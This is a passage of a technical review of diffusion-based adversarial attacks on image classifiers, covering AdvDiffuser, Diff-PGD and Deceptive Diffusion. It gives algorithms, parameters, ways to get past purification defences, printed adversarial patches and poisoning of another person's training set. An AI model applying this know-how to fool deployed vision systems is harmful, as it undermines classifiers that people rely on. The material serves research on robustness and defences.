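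4. Otherwise, raise the classifier's loss on $y$ with one PGD step,

$$z_{i+1} = \Pi_{z_0,\,\gamma\beta_t}\left(z_i + \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{z_i} L(z_i, y)\right),$$

and return to line 3, up to $I$ times in all.

5. Take the latest $z_i$ as $x_{t-1}$ and go back to line 2, until the image is finished.

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside an $\ell_2$ ball around $z_0$ with radius $\gamma\beta_t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\beta_t$ is the noise variance of the step. The limit applies separately to the change made within each denoising step. For $L$, Chen and colleagues use a normalised cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had found more effective than the usual version.

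The experiments used 100 denoising steps, $I = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, and 400 steps, $I = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.4$ on ImageNet. One ImageNet image can therefore take up to 10,000 classifier gradients, although the stopping rule in line 3 avoids many of them. A classifier rarely predicts $y$ from almost pure noise, so the attack probably does nothing in the earliest steps and starts working once the image is recognisable. After the attack succeeds at one step, the next denoising step, which again uses the label $y$, may restore the correct prediction, and the attack then resumes.

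### Differences from a likelihood gradient

AdvDiff moves the image toward a chosen wrong label by an amount proportional to the gradient, whereas AdvDiffuser moves it away from the true label by an amount that does not depend on the gradient's size.

AdvDiffuser also avoids the two problems of AdvDiff's untargeted variant, whose push is weakest when the classifier is confident and continues after the attack succeeds. AdvDiffuser's sign function keeps the push the same size regardless of the classifier's confidence, and its stopping rule ends the push once the classifier is wrong.

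The cap also makes the push much smaller than AdvDiff's. For a 28 × 28 digit with a gradient of size 5 at every pixel, in a step with $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t = 0.01$, AdvDiff with $s = 0.7$ moves each pixel by 0.035. AdvDiffuser with $\gamma = 0.4$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to the whole image to 0.004. Spread evenly, that is 0.00014 per pixel, about 250 times less than AdvDiff's change. A gradient ten times smaller would shrink AdvDiff's push tenfold but leave AdvDiffuser's unchanged.

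Chen and colleagues describe the alternation as a search for a saddle point, in which the diffusion model makes the image more probable while PGD raises the classifier's loss. They do not derive the distribution that the finished images follow. Dai and colleagues object to PGD steps for this reason and suggest replacing AdvDiffuser's PGD step with AdvDiff's gradient.

### What the later denoising steps remove

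PGD tends to produce a fine, irregular pattern that looks more like noise than image content, so the following denoising steps remove much of it. A change to an outline or a patch of background can look like real content, in which case the denoiser keeps it. Over hundreds of steps, the changes that remain should be those that look natural and still fool the classifier. The cap helps because it shrinks with $\beta_t$, which falls 200-fold from the first denoising step to the last, so the smallest changes come at the end, when few or no later steps can remove them.

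To test this, Chen and colleagues amplified the changes to some ImageNet photographs and found that they were "shape-specific", following the forms in the picture. A PGD-based attack on the same classifier left high-frequency noise instead. They judged a few examples by eye, and the target was an adversarially trained network. Kawar and colleagues noted that the gradient of such a network tends to add visible features anyway. The shapes may therefore come partly from the classifier.

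Results with ordinary classifiers are consistent with this. Dai and colleagues saw AdvDiffuser alter a mushroom's texture in tests where the default target was an undefended ResNet-50. On Collins and colleagues' account of guidance by such classifiers, denoising keeps the picture plausible but does not force the attack to use shapes.

Dai and colleagues also see the denoising as a weakness. It removes part of each adversarial perturbation, so the attacker needs larger PGD steps for enough of the attack to remain, and larger steps damage the image.

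### Keeping the main object of a reference image

With a reference image $x$, the attacker first needs to know which parts to protect. AdvDiffuser finds them with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to produce a rough heat map of the regions that most support a given class. The attacker computes this map for the true label on the target classifier and rescales it to values between 0 and 1, which gives a mask $m$. After the PGD attack at each step, the image becomes

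$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1 - m) \odot z, \qquad x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x,\ (1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1})I\right),$$

where $z$ is the attacked image and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The term $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the reference image with the amount of noise that belongs to that step. Where the mask is 1, the reference overwrites the generated image, and where it is 0, the attack has a free hand. At the last step the copy contains no noise, so the most salient pixels of the finished image are exactly those of the original.

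Even small mask values have a large effect because the mixing happens at every step. With a mask value of 0.01 and 400 steps, the generated image would keep only $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%, of its weight if the denoiser changed nothing in between, so only regions where the mask is practically zero can change freely.

The mask marks what the classifier relies on, which may not be the object. If a classifier recognises sharks mainly by the water around them, the mask protects the water and leaves the shark open to change. The mixing also happens after the attack and can undo some of it. The published algorithm returns the final mixture without classifying it again, so the attacker must check that it still fools the classifier. Huang and Tang replace Grad-CAM with a mask that needs no gradients, because they consider gradient-based maps unstable.

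### Results on faces and photographs

Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with the AC-GAN search of Song and colleagues at generating images from scratch on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The target was an adversarially trained gender classifier with 97.3% accuracy on ordinary portraits and 76.5% under a 50-step PGD attack limited to 8/255. AdvDiffuser succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the GAN search. It was also faster (12.8 seconds per image versus 23.6) and had a better FID (8.4 versus 15.6).

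Some of the GAN's outputs were not coherent faces, so part of the FID gap may come from the generators rather than the attacks. The comparison gives no FID for either generator without an attack. It also does not measure how many of the supposedly female faces people would still call female, a check that Song and colleagues had made on their own images using human labellers.

On ImageNet, the attack started from 1,000 photographs and was compared with two geometry-aware (GA) attacks from the winning entry in a 2021 competition on unrestricted attacks. Both GA attacks look for the smallest perturbation limit that works. GA-PGD changes pixels directly, while GA-FSA alters the style of the image and often shifts its colours. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The first column of figures gives the best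 known result for attacks limited to $\ell_\infty \le 4/255$.

| Target classifier | Limit of 4/255 | AdvDiffuser | GA-PGD | GA-FSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman) | 34.9 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 29.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

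On the three adversarially trained networks, AdvDiffuser's images had an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the originals, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the GA attacks. Their FID was 26 to 27, compared with 49 to 69. AdvDiffuser keeps its LPIPS low partly by copying the salient pixels from the original, which the GA attacks don't do. The comparison omits each network's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so readers can't tell how many of the errors existed before the attack.

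AdvDiffuser's results on CIFAR-10 are weaker than the paper's abstract claims. The abstract reports success rates near 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The CIFAR-10 table, whose caption calls its values attack success rates, lists 0.27% for an undefended network and 9.81%, 11.10% and 11.77% for three robust ones. These values must be the accuracy that remained after the attack, as in the ImageNet table, because an attack that sometimes fools robust networks should not almost always fail on an undefended one. AdvDiffuser therefore left the robust networks wrong on 88% to 90% of images, far more than the 17% to 20% for GA-PGD, but the claim of nearly 100% holds only for ImageNet and CelebA.

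### How much change the attack can inject

Chen and colleagues cap each step but give no limit for the whole run. Adding up the radii gives a rough ceiling of $\gamma\sum_t \beta_t$ on the total length of the pushes. The calculation below is an estimate from the published formula, not a figure they report, and it assumes the linear noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

The 1,000 values of $\beta_t$ in that schedule add up to 10.05. Code for running it with fewer steps, such as Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.vision.pytorch.dit.layers.schedulers*, multiplies each $\beta_t$ by $1000/T$, which leaves the sum unchanged. The ceiling is then

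$$0.1 \times 10.05 \approx 1.0 \ \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad 0.4 \times 10.05 \approx 4.0 \ \text{(ImageNet)}$$

for pixel values from −1 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale in which researchers usually state attack limits, the ceilings are 0.5 and 2.0. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, the ImageNet total is just over one of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value.

These totals look too small to explain the results. The three robust CIFAR-10 networks keep 80% to 82% accuracy against the best known attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the maximum total calculated here. Even if all of AdvDiffuser's pushes pointed in the best possible direction, most images should still be classified correctly, yet accuracy fell to around 10%. On ImageNet, the robust networks kept 29% to 38% accuracy against perturbations of up to four brightness steps, but less than 1% against AdvDiffuser.

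Denoising may account for the difference. The ceiling limits only what the attack adds, so the finished image can change by more. Each denoising step scales the image up slightly, so a change made halfway through the full schedule would end up about 3.6 times as large if the denoiser did not otherwise alter it. A small push may also lead the denoiser to produce something different. Regenerating part of a photograph changes it even without an attack, and some of those changes may cause errors. Chen and colleagues report that AdvDiffuser beat the GA attacks on every distance measure except the largest change to a single pixel, which suggests that parts of the image changed far more than the pushes alone would allow. Running the same procedure with $\gamma = 0$ would show how many errors regeneration alone causes.

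Another possibility is that the experiments did not follow the published formula exactly. The PGD update has no step size, so taken literally it moves every pixel value by 1, half of the full range. For a 256 × 256 colour image, this step is about 443 long, and the projection then shrinks it to at most 0.02. Each new step would almost entirely replace the result of the previous iterations, so 25 iterations would achieve little more than one. An ordinary PGD attack takes steps smaller than the radius, and the experiments probably did too.

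The published algorithm also omits the random noise that DDPM adds at each step, although the equations in the text include it. Without that noise, a DDPM step removes about twice as much of the predicted noise as a DDIM step, so the image would soon contain less noise than the network was trained to handle at that step.

The code should settle both points, but it may never have been released. The paper calls AdvDiffuser open source and links to a repository under the GitHub account lafeat. That repository was last updated in July 2023, and it probably contained no code, because in late 2024 GitHub listed no programming language for it but listed Python for the account's other five repositories.

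Anyone comparing against AdvDiffuser may thus have to reconstruct it, as Dai and colleagues did, and this helps explain why its results vary so much. Huang and Tang measured a success rate of 91.4% on an undefended ResNet-50, with an FID of 45.4 and an LPIPS of 0.137. Chen and colleagues had reported an FID of 20.9 and an LPIPS of 0.03 for an undefended network. Huang and Tang present their comparison as one of targeted attacks, but the published AdvDiffuser has no target label, so they must have modified the method or counted any wrong answer as a success. The difference in FID may also come partly from different sets of images.

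### Training a generator on attacked images

An attacker can also move the whole attack into the training of the diffusion model. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) ran an untargeted PGD attack on the 60,000 MNIST training images, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, and fooled their classifier with 51,918 of them. They then trained a new diffusion model on these attacked images with the original labels. The model uses a standard sampler with no classifier gradient, yet the classifier disagreed with the requested label on 93.6% of 1,000 generated digits, compared with 0.5% for a model trained on clean digits. Each new target classifier requires a new attack on the training set and a new diffusion model, whereas AdvDiffuser can switch classifiers without retraining. When they replaced only part of the training set with attacked images, the classifier's accuracy on the generated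 digits fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Someone who secretly alters a fifth of another person's training set could therefore cause about a fifth of the resulting model's outputs to be misclassified.

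## Attacking an existing image through a diffusion denoiser

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents Diff-PGD (diffusion-based projected gradient descent), which runs a PGD attack on an existing photograph but passes the image briefly through a diffusion model before classifying it. The attack computes how each input pixel affects the classifier's loss on the denoised image and uses this to change the photograph, rather than adding the classifier's gradient during denoising. Changes that the denoiser removes don't affect the loss, so the attack favours changes that survive denoising.

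### Noising and denoising a photograph

The denoising pass is a method called SDEdit, which Meng, He and colleagues (2021) developed to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. It adds noise to an image only up to an intermediate step $K$, then runs the reverse process from there. The noise hides fine detail but leaves the overall structure visible, and the diffusion model fills in new detail. More noise makes the result more realistic but less like the input. For stroke paintings, Meng and colleagues found that going 30% to 60% of the way to pure noise worked well.

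A photograph is already realistic, so it needs much less denoising. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues use DDIM with 50 steps in place of the original 1,000 and set $K = 3$, which is about 6% of the way to pure noise. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 26 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and the photograph keeps a weight of 0.98. The attack limits its perturbation to 16 on the same scale, so the noise is larger than the perturbation it covers.

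### The attack loop

The attacker needs a photograph $x$ with true label $y$, a limit on the change, a step size $\eta$ and a number of iterations $n$. Starting with $x^0 = x$, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image $x^k$ and denoise it in $K$ steps. Call the cleaned image $x_0^k$.
2. Classify $x_0^k$ and compute the loss on the true label.
3. Differentiate that loss back through the denoiser to the pixels of $x^k$.
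4. Move every pixel of $x^k$ by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and bring the result back inside the limit around $x$.

As a formula, this is

$$x_0^{k} = \mathrm{SDEdit}(x^{k}, K), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^{k}} L(x_0^{k}, y)\right).$$

The only difference from ordinary PGD is that the loss depends on $x_0^k$ instead of $x^k$. Each iteration draws new noise, so a change that works with only one noise pattern gains little over the whole run. After $n$ iterations, the attacker runs SDEdit once more on $x^n$ to obtain $x_0^n$.

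### Two outputs

The attack produces an altered input $x^n$, which obeys the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and a cleaned image $x_0^n$, which looks less noisy and more natural. Xue and colleagues present $x_0^n$ as the realistic adversarial image.

$x^n$ is also hard to purify. SDEdit is essentially the defence that *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposes, so Diff-PGD in effect attacks a classifier protected by it. In Xue and colleagues' tests, $x^n$ fooled a ResNet-50 with purified inputs far more often than an ordinary PGD image did.

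The limit does not apply to $x_0^n$, because the last denoising pass can change a pixel by more than the attack was allowed to. The published listing returns both $x_0^n$ and $x^n$ without classifying them. The attacker has to check both, because the last pass uses noise that was not used in the loop, and the loss never depends on how the classifier labels $x^n$ itself.

To show what the attack changes, Xue and colleagues subtracted the adversarial images from the originals and magnified the differences. PGD's changes were high-frequency noise with little relation to the picture, while those in $x_0^n$ were smoother and followed local patterns. But the changes in $x_0^n$ also include any that the denoiser would have made without an attack. Comparing $x_0^n$ with a copy of the original that had been noised and denoised in the same way, but not attacked, would isolate the attack's contribution.

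### Masks, styles and printed patches

A masked version, Diff-rPGD, confines the changes to a region that the attacker chooses. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, whereas AdvDiffuser's mask has high values where it protects the image. In the listing by Xue and colleagues, each denoising step ends by replacing everything outside the region:

$$x_i \leftarrow M \odot x_i + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{x}_i,$$

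where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the current input with the amount of noise that belongs to step $i$. The denoiser thus fills in the region with its real surroundings in place, which helps the two to match. The PGD update also applies only inside the region. As in AdvDiffuser, the protected part of the finished image is identical to the photograph. Xue and colleagues tested the method on randomly placed squares covering 16% of the image. In the examples they show, the attacked square blends in better than it does with ordinary PGD.

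The style version makes part of an image resemble a reference picture, for example by giving a car the colour and texture of another car. An earlier method, AdvCam, optimises style, realism and misclassification together, and the attacker has to balance them. Xue and colleagues first restyle the region without considering the classifier, then run the masked attack on the result. The denoising also removes some of the artefacts from restyling.

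Xue and colleagues drop the distance limit for printed patches. In each iteration, the attacker places the cleaned patch on a photograph of the object with a random position, size and brightness, so that the patch will work under varied conditions. They printed a patch based on a green apple and photographed it with a computer mouse, and the classifier labelled the mouse an artichoke. With a patch based on a cat, the classifier labelled a backpack a Yorkshire terrier, the wrong label they had chosen. They show ten further camera views for each object, but two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works.

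### Memory cost and the constant-Jacobian shortcut

Differentiating through the denoiser is expensive. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is

$$\nabla_{x^k} L = \left(\frac{\partial x_0^k}{\partial x^k}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0^k} L.$$

The matrix in brackets is the denoiser's Jacobian, which describes how much each pixel of the cleaned image changes with each pixel of the input. It is the product of the Jacobians of the individual denoising steps. The standard way to compute the gradient keeps the intermediate values of every step in memory, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In an example from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), a diffusion model for 256 × 256 images occupies 2 GB, but tracking gradients through five of its denoising steps requires up to 25 GB.

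Xue and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that replaces the whole Jacobian with a constant $c$:

$$\nabla_{x^k} L \approx c\,\nabla_{x_0^k} L.$$

The attacker still runs the denoiser to obtain $x_0^k$, but differentiates only through the classifier. The attacker then applies this gradient directly to $x^k$, as if each input pixel affected only the same pixel of the output. Any positive $c$ gives the same update, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

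With $K = 3$ and 10 iterations, the shortcut reduced the time per image from 10 seconds to 5 and memory use from about 20 GB to 4 GB. Xue and colleagues describe this as saving 50% of the time and 75% of the memory. The faster version still succeeded 99.6% of the time with a limit of 16/255 and 98.8% with 8/255, and both figures rose to 100% with 15 iterations.

*DreamFusion* (2022), which describes a way to make 3D objects from text with an image diffusion model, had already left out the denoising network's Jacobian. According to *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022), the DreamFusion researchers found that leaving it out worked better than including it.

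A possible reason comes from *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models. It cites experiments by Ahn and others in which the denoiser's Jacobian was approximately diagonal, and often close to a multiple of the identity matrix. If the Jacobian is diagonal, each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position. If the diagonal entries are also all positive, the shortcut gives the correct sign for every pixel, so Diff-PGD's update is the same as with the exact gradient.

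But the approximation cannot be exact. If the Jacobian were the same constant everywhere, the denoiser would preserve PGD's noise as well as it preserves a change to an outline, and Diff-PGD would have little advantage over PGD. The classifier still receives the denoised image, but the approximation discards information about which changes survive denoising.

The approximation is much more plausible in Diff-PGD, where it has to hold over only three steps, between two nearly identical pictures, than in AdvDiff's shift of the starting noise, which relies on it over the entire reverse process.

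Results from another attack suggest that using the exact gradient helps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) optimises the starting noise from which a diffusion model reconstructs a photograph. Against the ResNet-50 whose gradient it used, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with a constant Jacobian and 99.7% with the exact gradient. On other classifiers, the average success rate was 75.3% with the constant Jacobian and 88.0% with the exact gradient. The gradient may not explain the whole gap, because the constant-Jacobian version used 50 denoising steps and the exact version used 10. The attack also became weaker when it computed exact gradients through more than ten steps.

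Attackers can also compute exact gradients with less memory:

- Gradient checkpointing, which Jiang and colleagues use, stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when it needs them.
- *DiffAttack* (2023), a paper on attacking purification defences, processes the denoising steps in segments. This method is unrelated to the DiffAttack in AdvDiff's comparison.
- The adjoint method, used in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps, but it does not work with DDPM-based purifiers, which denoise in discrete steps.

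Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, question whether the attacker needs the denoiser. In their measurements, Diff-PGD with 50 iterations took about 23 seconds per image at 256 × 256 pixels and about 50 seconds at 512 × 512. Their own attack, which takes its gradient from a classifier trained on noisy images, took about 2 seconds at the smaller size and 3 at the larger.

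### Success rates

The main experiments used 250 photographs from ImageNet, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, and an undefended ResNet-50 as the target. Xue and colleagues ran 10 iterations with a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel, twice the common limit. They plot the success rate by number of iterations and describe the rate as high after more than five. After five iterations, each pixel of the input can have changed by at most 10/255. The attack also succeeded against two vision transformers, at rates of 100% on ViT-base and 99.6% on BEiT-large.

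In Lei and colleagues' independent test on ResNet-50, Diff-PGD succeeded 100% of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 99.0% of the time with a limit of 8/255. Ordinary PGD succeeded 100% of the time with both limits and needs much less computation. Diff-PGD's possible advantages are more natural images and better results against defences and other classifiers.

As with AdvDiffuser, the denoising alone may cause some of the classifier's errors on $x_0^n$. When Jiang and colleagues passed unattacked photographs through a diffusion purifier, a classifier's error rate rose from 6.8% to 15.4%. The effect is probably smaller for Diff-PGD, which adds little noise, but a tester can measure it by running SDEdit on the original photographs.

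### A survey of how realistic the images look

Xue and colleagues also surveyed 87 people, most of whom were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. They picked ten ImageNet photographs at random and attacked each with PGD and with Diff-PGD, using a limit of 16/255 for both. Each question showed the original and the two attacked versions in random order. Participants were told that some images contained malicious noise, and they selected every image they thought was realistic.

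Survey participants selected the Diff-PGD images more often than the PGD images. Xue and colleagues chart the rates but don't state the numbers. The result supports their claim that Diff-PGD is harder to notice, at least under these conditions. Seeing the three versions together makes PGD's noise easier to spot, and the noise is stronger at 16/255 than at the usual 8/255. The survey asked only about realism, so it does not test whether people still recognised the true class.

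Jiang and colleagues, however, found that Diff-PGD left noticeable perturbations when they added momentum, which means that each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. They judged a few examples by eye, and the momentum may have made the changes more visible.

### The three designs compared

The times below come from different hardware and image sizes, so they give only a rough idea of how much compute each method needs. The number of denoising steps is easier to compare, but each step of Diff-PGD takes more compute when the attacker differentiates through it.

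| | AdvDiff | AdvDiffuser | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the gradient enters | After each denoising step, and in the starting noise | After each denoising step, through a short PGD attack | In the input photograph, outside the denoising |
| What the classifier receives | The partly denoised image, and the finished image after each run | The partly denoised image | The photograph after noising and denoising |
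| Reference image | Not used | Optional | Required |
| What limits the change | Only the guidance scales | An $\ell_2$ cap on the attack at each step | An $\ell_\infty$ limit on $x^n$, but none on $x_0^n$ |
| Denoising steps per ImageNet image | 1,000 (5 runs of 200) | 400 | 33 (11 passes of 3) |
| Reported time per image | 9.2 s | 12.8 s on CelebA; 38.6 s on ImageNet in Dai and colleagues' version | 10 s with about 20 GB of memory; 5 s with 4 GB using the shortcut |

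## Getting a useful gradient from a classifier trained on clean images

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser both run the target classifier on partly denoised images, although most classifiers have trained only on clean ones. Guidance theory calls for the probability that a noisy image $x_t$ will turn into an image with the label $y_a$. Many finished images could develop from the same $x_t$, so the correct value is an average over all of them:

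$$p(y_a \mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p(x_0 \mid x_t)}\left[\,p_f(y_a \mid x_0)\,\right].$$

Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images to approximate this average. An ordinary target classifier has not been trained on noisy images, so its output for $x_t$ may have little to do with the average. Most of the remedies come from researchers who had the same problem when guiding image generation with off-the-shelf classifiers.

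### How noise affects the gradient

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *GradCheck* using synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball, each at a random place on a white background. A small network trained on clean pictures was 99.2% accurate on clean pictures but only 26.65% accurate on pictures with the diffusion model's noise, against 25% for guessing. When trained on noisy pictures instead, the same network reached 64.1% on noisy pictures and over 99% on clean ones.

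A moderate amount of noise can be enough to reduce a classifier trained on clean images to guessing. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a network to recognise female faces in clean celebrity portraits. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps. Under their noise schedule, the portrait still has a weight of about 0.88 at the end of that quarter, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 61 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Sampling reverses these steps, so such a classifier is no better than guessing for roughly the first three quarters of sampling.

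The direction of the gradient also becomes unreliable. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues compared the direction of the guidance at each step with its direction one step earlier. The directions were similar with the noise-trained classifier, but with the clean-trained one they were almost at right angles for most of the process, as two random directions in a high-dimensional space would be.

This matters because guidance works by adding up many small pushes. In the earlier example, pushes of 0.035 in a constant direction added up to 1.75 after 50 steps, compared with 0.71 for the noise. Pushes in unrelated directions would partly cancel and add up to only about 0.25.

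Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AdvDiff's guidance is ineffective early in sampling, because the target classifier cannot classify such noisy images. AdvDiff still succeeds against undefended classifiers, presumably because guidance in the last steps, when the image is nearly clean, is enough. Dai and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier for the noisy steps. This would give better gradients there, but they would come from a surrogate, so the finished image might not fool the target.

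### Classifying the denoised estimate

The most common remedy is to classify the denoised estimate $\hat{x}_0$ instead of $x_t$. Its justification is Tweedie's formula, which gives the average of all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The diffusion model's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates $-\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$. Substituting it gives the formula for $\hat{x}_0$ from the first section, so $\hat{x}_0$ is the model's estimate of this average.

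For example, suppose that an image has a single pixel, which is either white (+1) or black (−1) with equal probability. At a step with $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} = 0.6$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the noisy pixel is 0.4, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.68 that the clean pixel is white. A perfect diffusion model would predict noise of 0.231, and the denoised estimate would be

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.231}{0.6} \approx 0.36 = 0.68 \times 1 + 0.32 \times (-1).$$

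The estimate is a noise-free grey pixel, but no real image in this example is grey. If the classifier gives $y_a$ a probability of 0.9 for white and 0.1 for black, the correct value of $p(y_a \mid x_t)$ is $0.68 \times 0.9 + 0.32 \times 0.1 \approx 0.64$. The classifier's output for the grey pixel could be quite different, because it was never trained on grey. The two values are certain to agree only if the classifier's probability changes linearly with the pixel. For real images, the early estimates are blurry mixtures of many possible pictures, and the approximation improves as sampling narrows the possibilities.

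*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this kind of guidance does not approximate the correct gradient and explains its success as ordinary optimisation. Early in sampling, the image changes so much between steps that the classifier's loss goes up and down. Later the changes are small, and the paper proves that, under standard smoothness assumptions, each guidance step then lowers the loss by at least a fixed proportion. An attacker wants a low loss, so the lack of a basis in Bayes' rule matters less than it does to someone who wants correct samples of a class.

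The attacker needs the gradient with respect to $x_t$, which requires differentiating through both the classifier and the diffusion network:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid \hat{x}_0).$$

This takes much more memory than AdvDiff's gradient, though it covers only one run of the diffusion network at a time. It also filters the gradient. Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows that for a perfect model

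$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t].$$

The covariance matrix is large in directions where the possible clean images differ and small where they agree. It can therefore preserve a push toward a different outline, but it mostly removes a push toward a pixel pattern that appears in none of the possible images. Replacing the matrix with a constant, as the faster version of Diff-PGD does, removes this filtering.

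Vaeth and colleagues (2025) found that the portrait classifier kept most of its accuracy on noisy images when it received the denoised estimate. The gradient also became much steadier from step to step, though still less steady than that of a noise-trained classifier.

### Differentiating through a decoder

With a latent diffusion model, the attacker has to decode the sample before classifying it, a step that AdvDiff's listing omits. For Stable Diffusion, Collins and colleagues do the following with the noisy latent $z_t$ at each guided step:

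1. Predict the noise in $z_t$ and compute the denoised latent $\hat{z}_0$.
2. Decode $\hat{z}_0$ into an image.
3. Classify the image and compute the log-probability of $y_a$.
4. Differentiate back through the classifier, the decoder and the diffusion network to obtain a gradient with respect to $z_t$.

Decoding $z_t$ directly would add a second mismatch, because the decoder was trained on latents of clean images. Decoding the denoised latent instead reduces both mismatches, but Tweedie's formula applies only in latent space. The average of several latents may not decode to the average of their images, so early estimates may look stranger than a blurry image.

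The decoder also restricts the attack. If it enlarges each side by a factor of 8, each position in the latent corresponds to a block of 64 pixels that the attacker cannot set independently. Small adversarial patterns are still possible, since AdvDiff's attack on ImageNet also changed latents.

The extra computation is considerable. Collins and colleagues report about 103 seconds per image with 200 sampling steps on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with the 9.2 seconds that Dai and colleagues report for AdvDiff on their own hardware. Some of the extra time comes from other additions, such as repeating some denoising steps to repair the image.

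### Averaging over image transformations

Even on clean images, an ordinary classifier's gradient mixes visible features with pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. The patterns depend on the exact position of each pixel, so a small shift or crop weakens them, whereas a shifted beak is still a beak. Shen and colleagues use this difference by applying several random transformations $\tau$ to the denoised estimate and averaging the gradients:

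$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid \tau(\hat{x}_0)).$$

The transformations shift, resize or recolour the image, or blank out part of it. The parts of the gradient that favour pixel patterns differ between transformed copies and largely cancel, while the parts that favour visible features add up. Collins and colleagues use a close variant that averages the classifier's raw scores before taking the gradient.

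The method rests on a theorem about noise. Suppose that the classifier's loss $\ell$ is bounded by $C$, and let $\hat\ell(x)$ be its average over copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Shen and colleagues prove that, however abruptly $\ell$ changes, the average satisfies

$$|\hat\ell(x) - \hat\ell(x')| \le C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

A classifier trained on noisy images is reportedly less sensitive to adversarial gradients than one trained on clean images. With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, moving the image by a distance of 0.1 changes the average loss by at most 0.16. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the limit is 1.6, which is too large to rule out any change, so the protection weakens as sampling approaches the finished image.

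The guarantee is also weak at the scale of real attacks. On a pixel scale of −1 to 1, the usual limit of 8/255 allows a 256 × 256 colour image to move by a distance of up to 28, far beyond the range where the theorem gives any guarantee at either noise level. The theorem describes an exact average, which a noise-trained network only approximates. It gives a reason to expect steadier gradients from noise training but does not show that the resulting classifier resists attack.

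Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a large image would require too many copies, so Shen and colleagues averaged it over transformations of the image instead. To show the effect, they started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward "cock" or "goldfinch" without a diffusion model. An ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a noise-trained classifier each produced something that resembled the bird. When they averaged the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient over ten transformations, the bird's colours and shape began to appear.

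Collins and colleagues tested their attack on ResNet-50 with and without transformations. The transformations slightly reduced its success rate, from 98.7% to 96.9%, but the average error rate of eight other classifiers on the same images rose from 42% to 52%. FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs worsened from 56.7 to 66.5. They report that more visible features of the adversarial class appeared in the images, which would explain why other classifiers were fooled more often.

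### Normalising and smoothing the gradient

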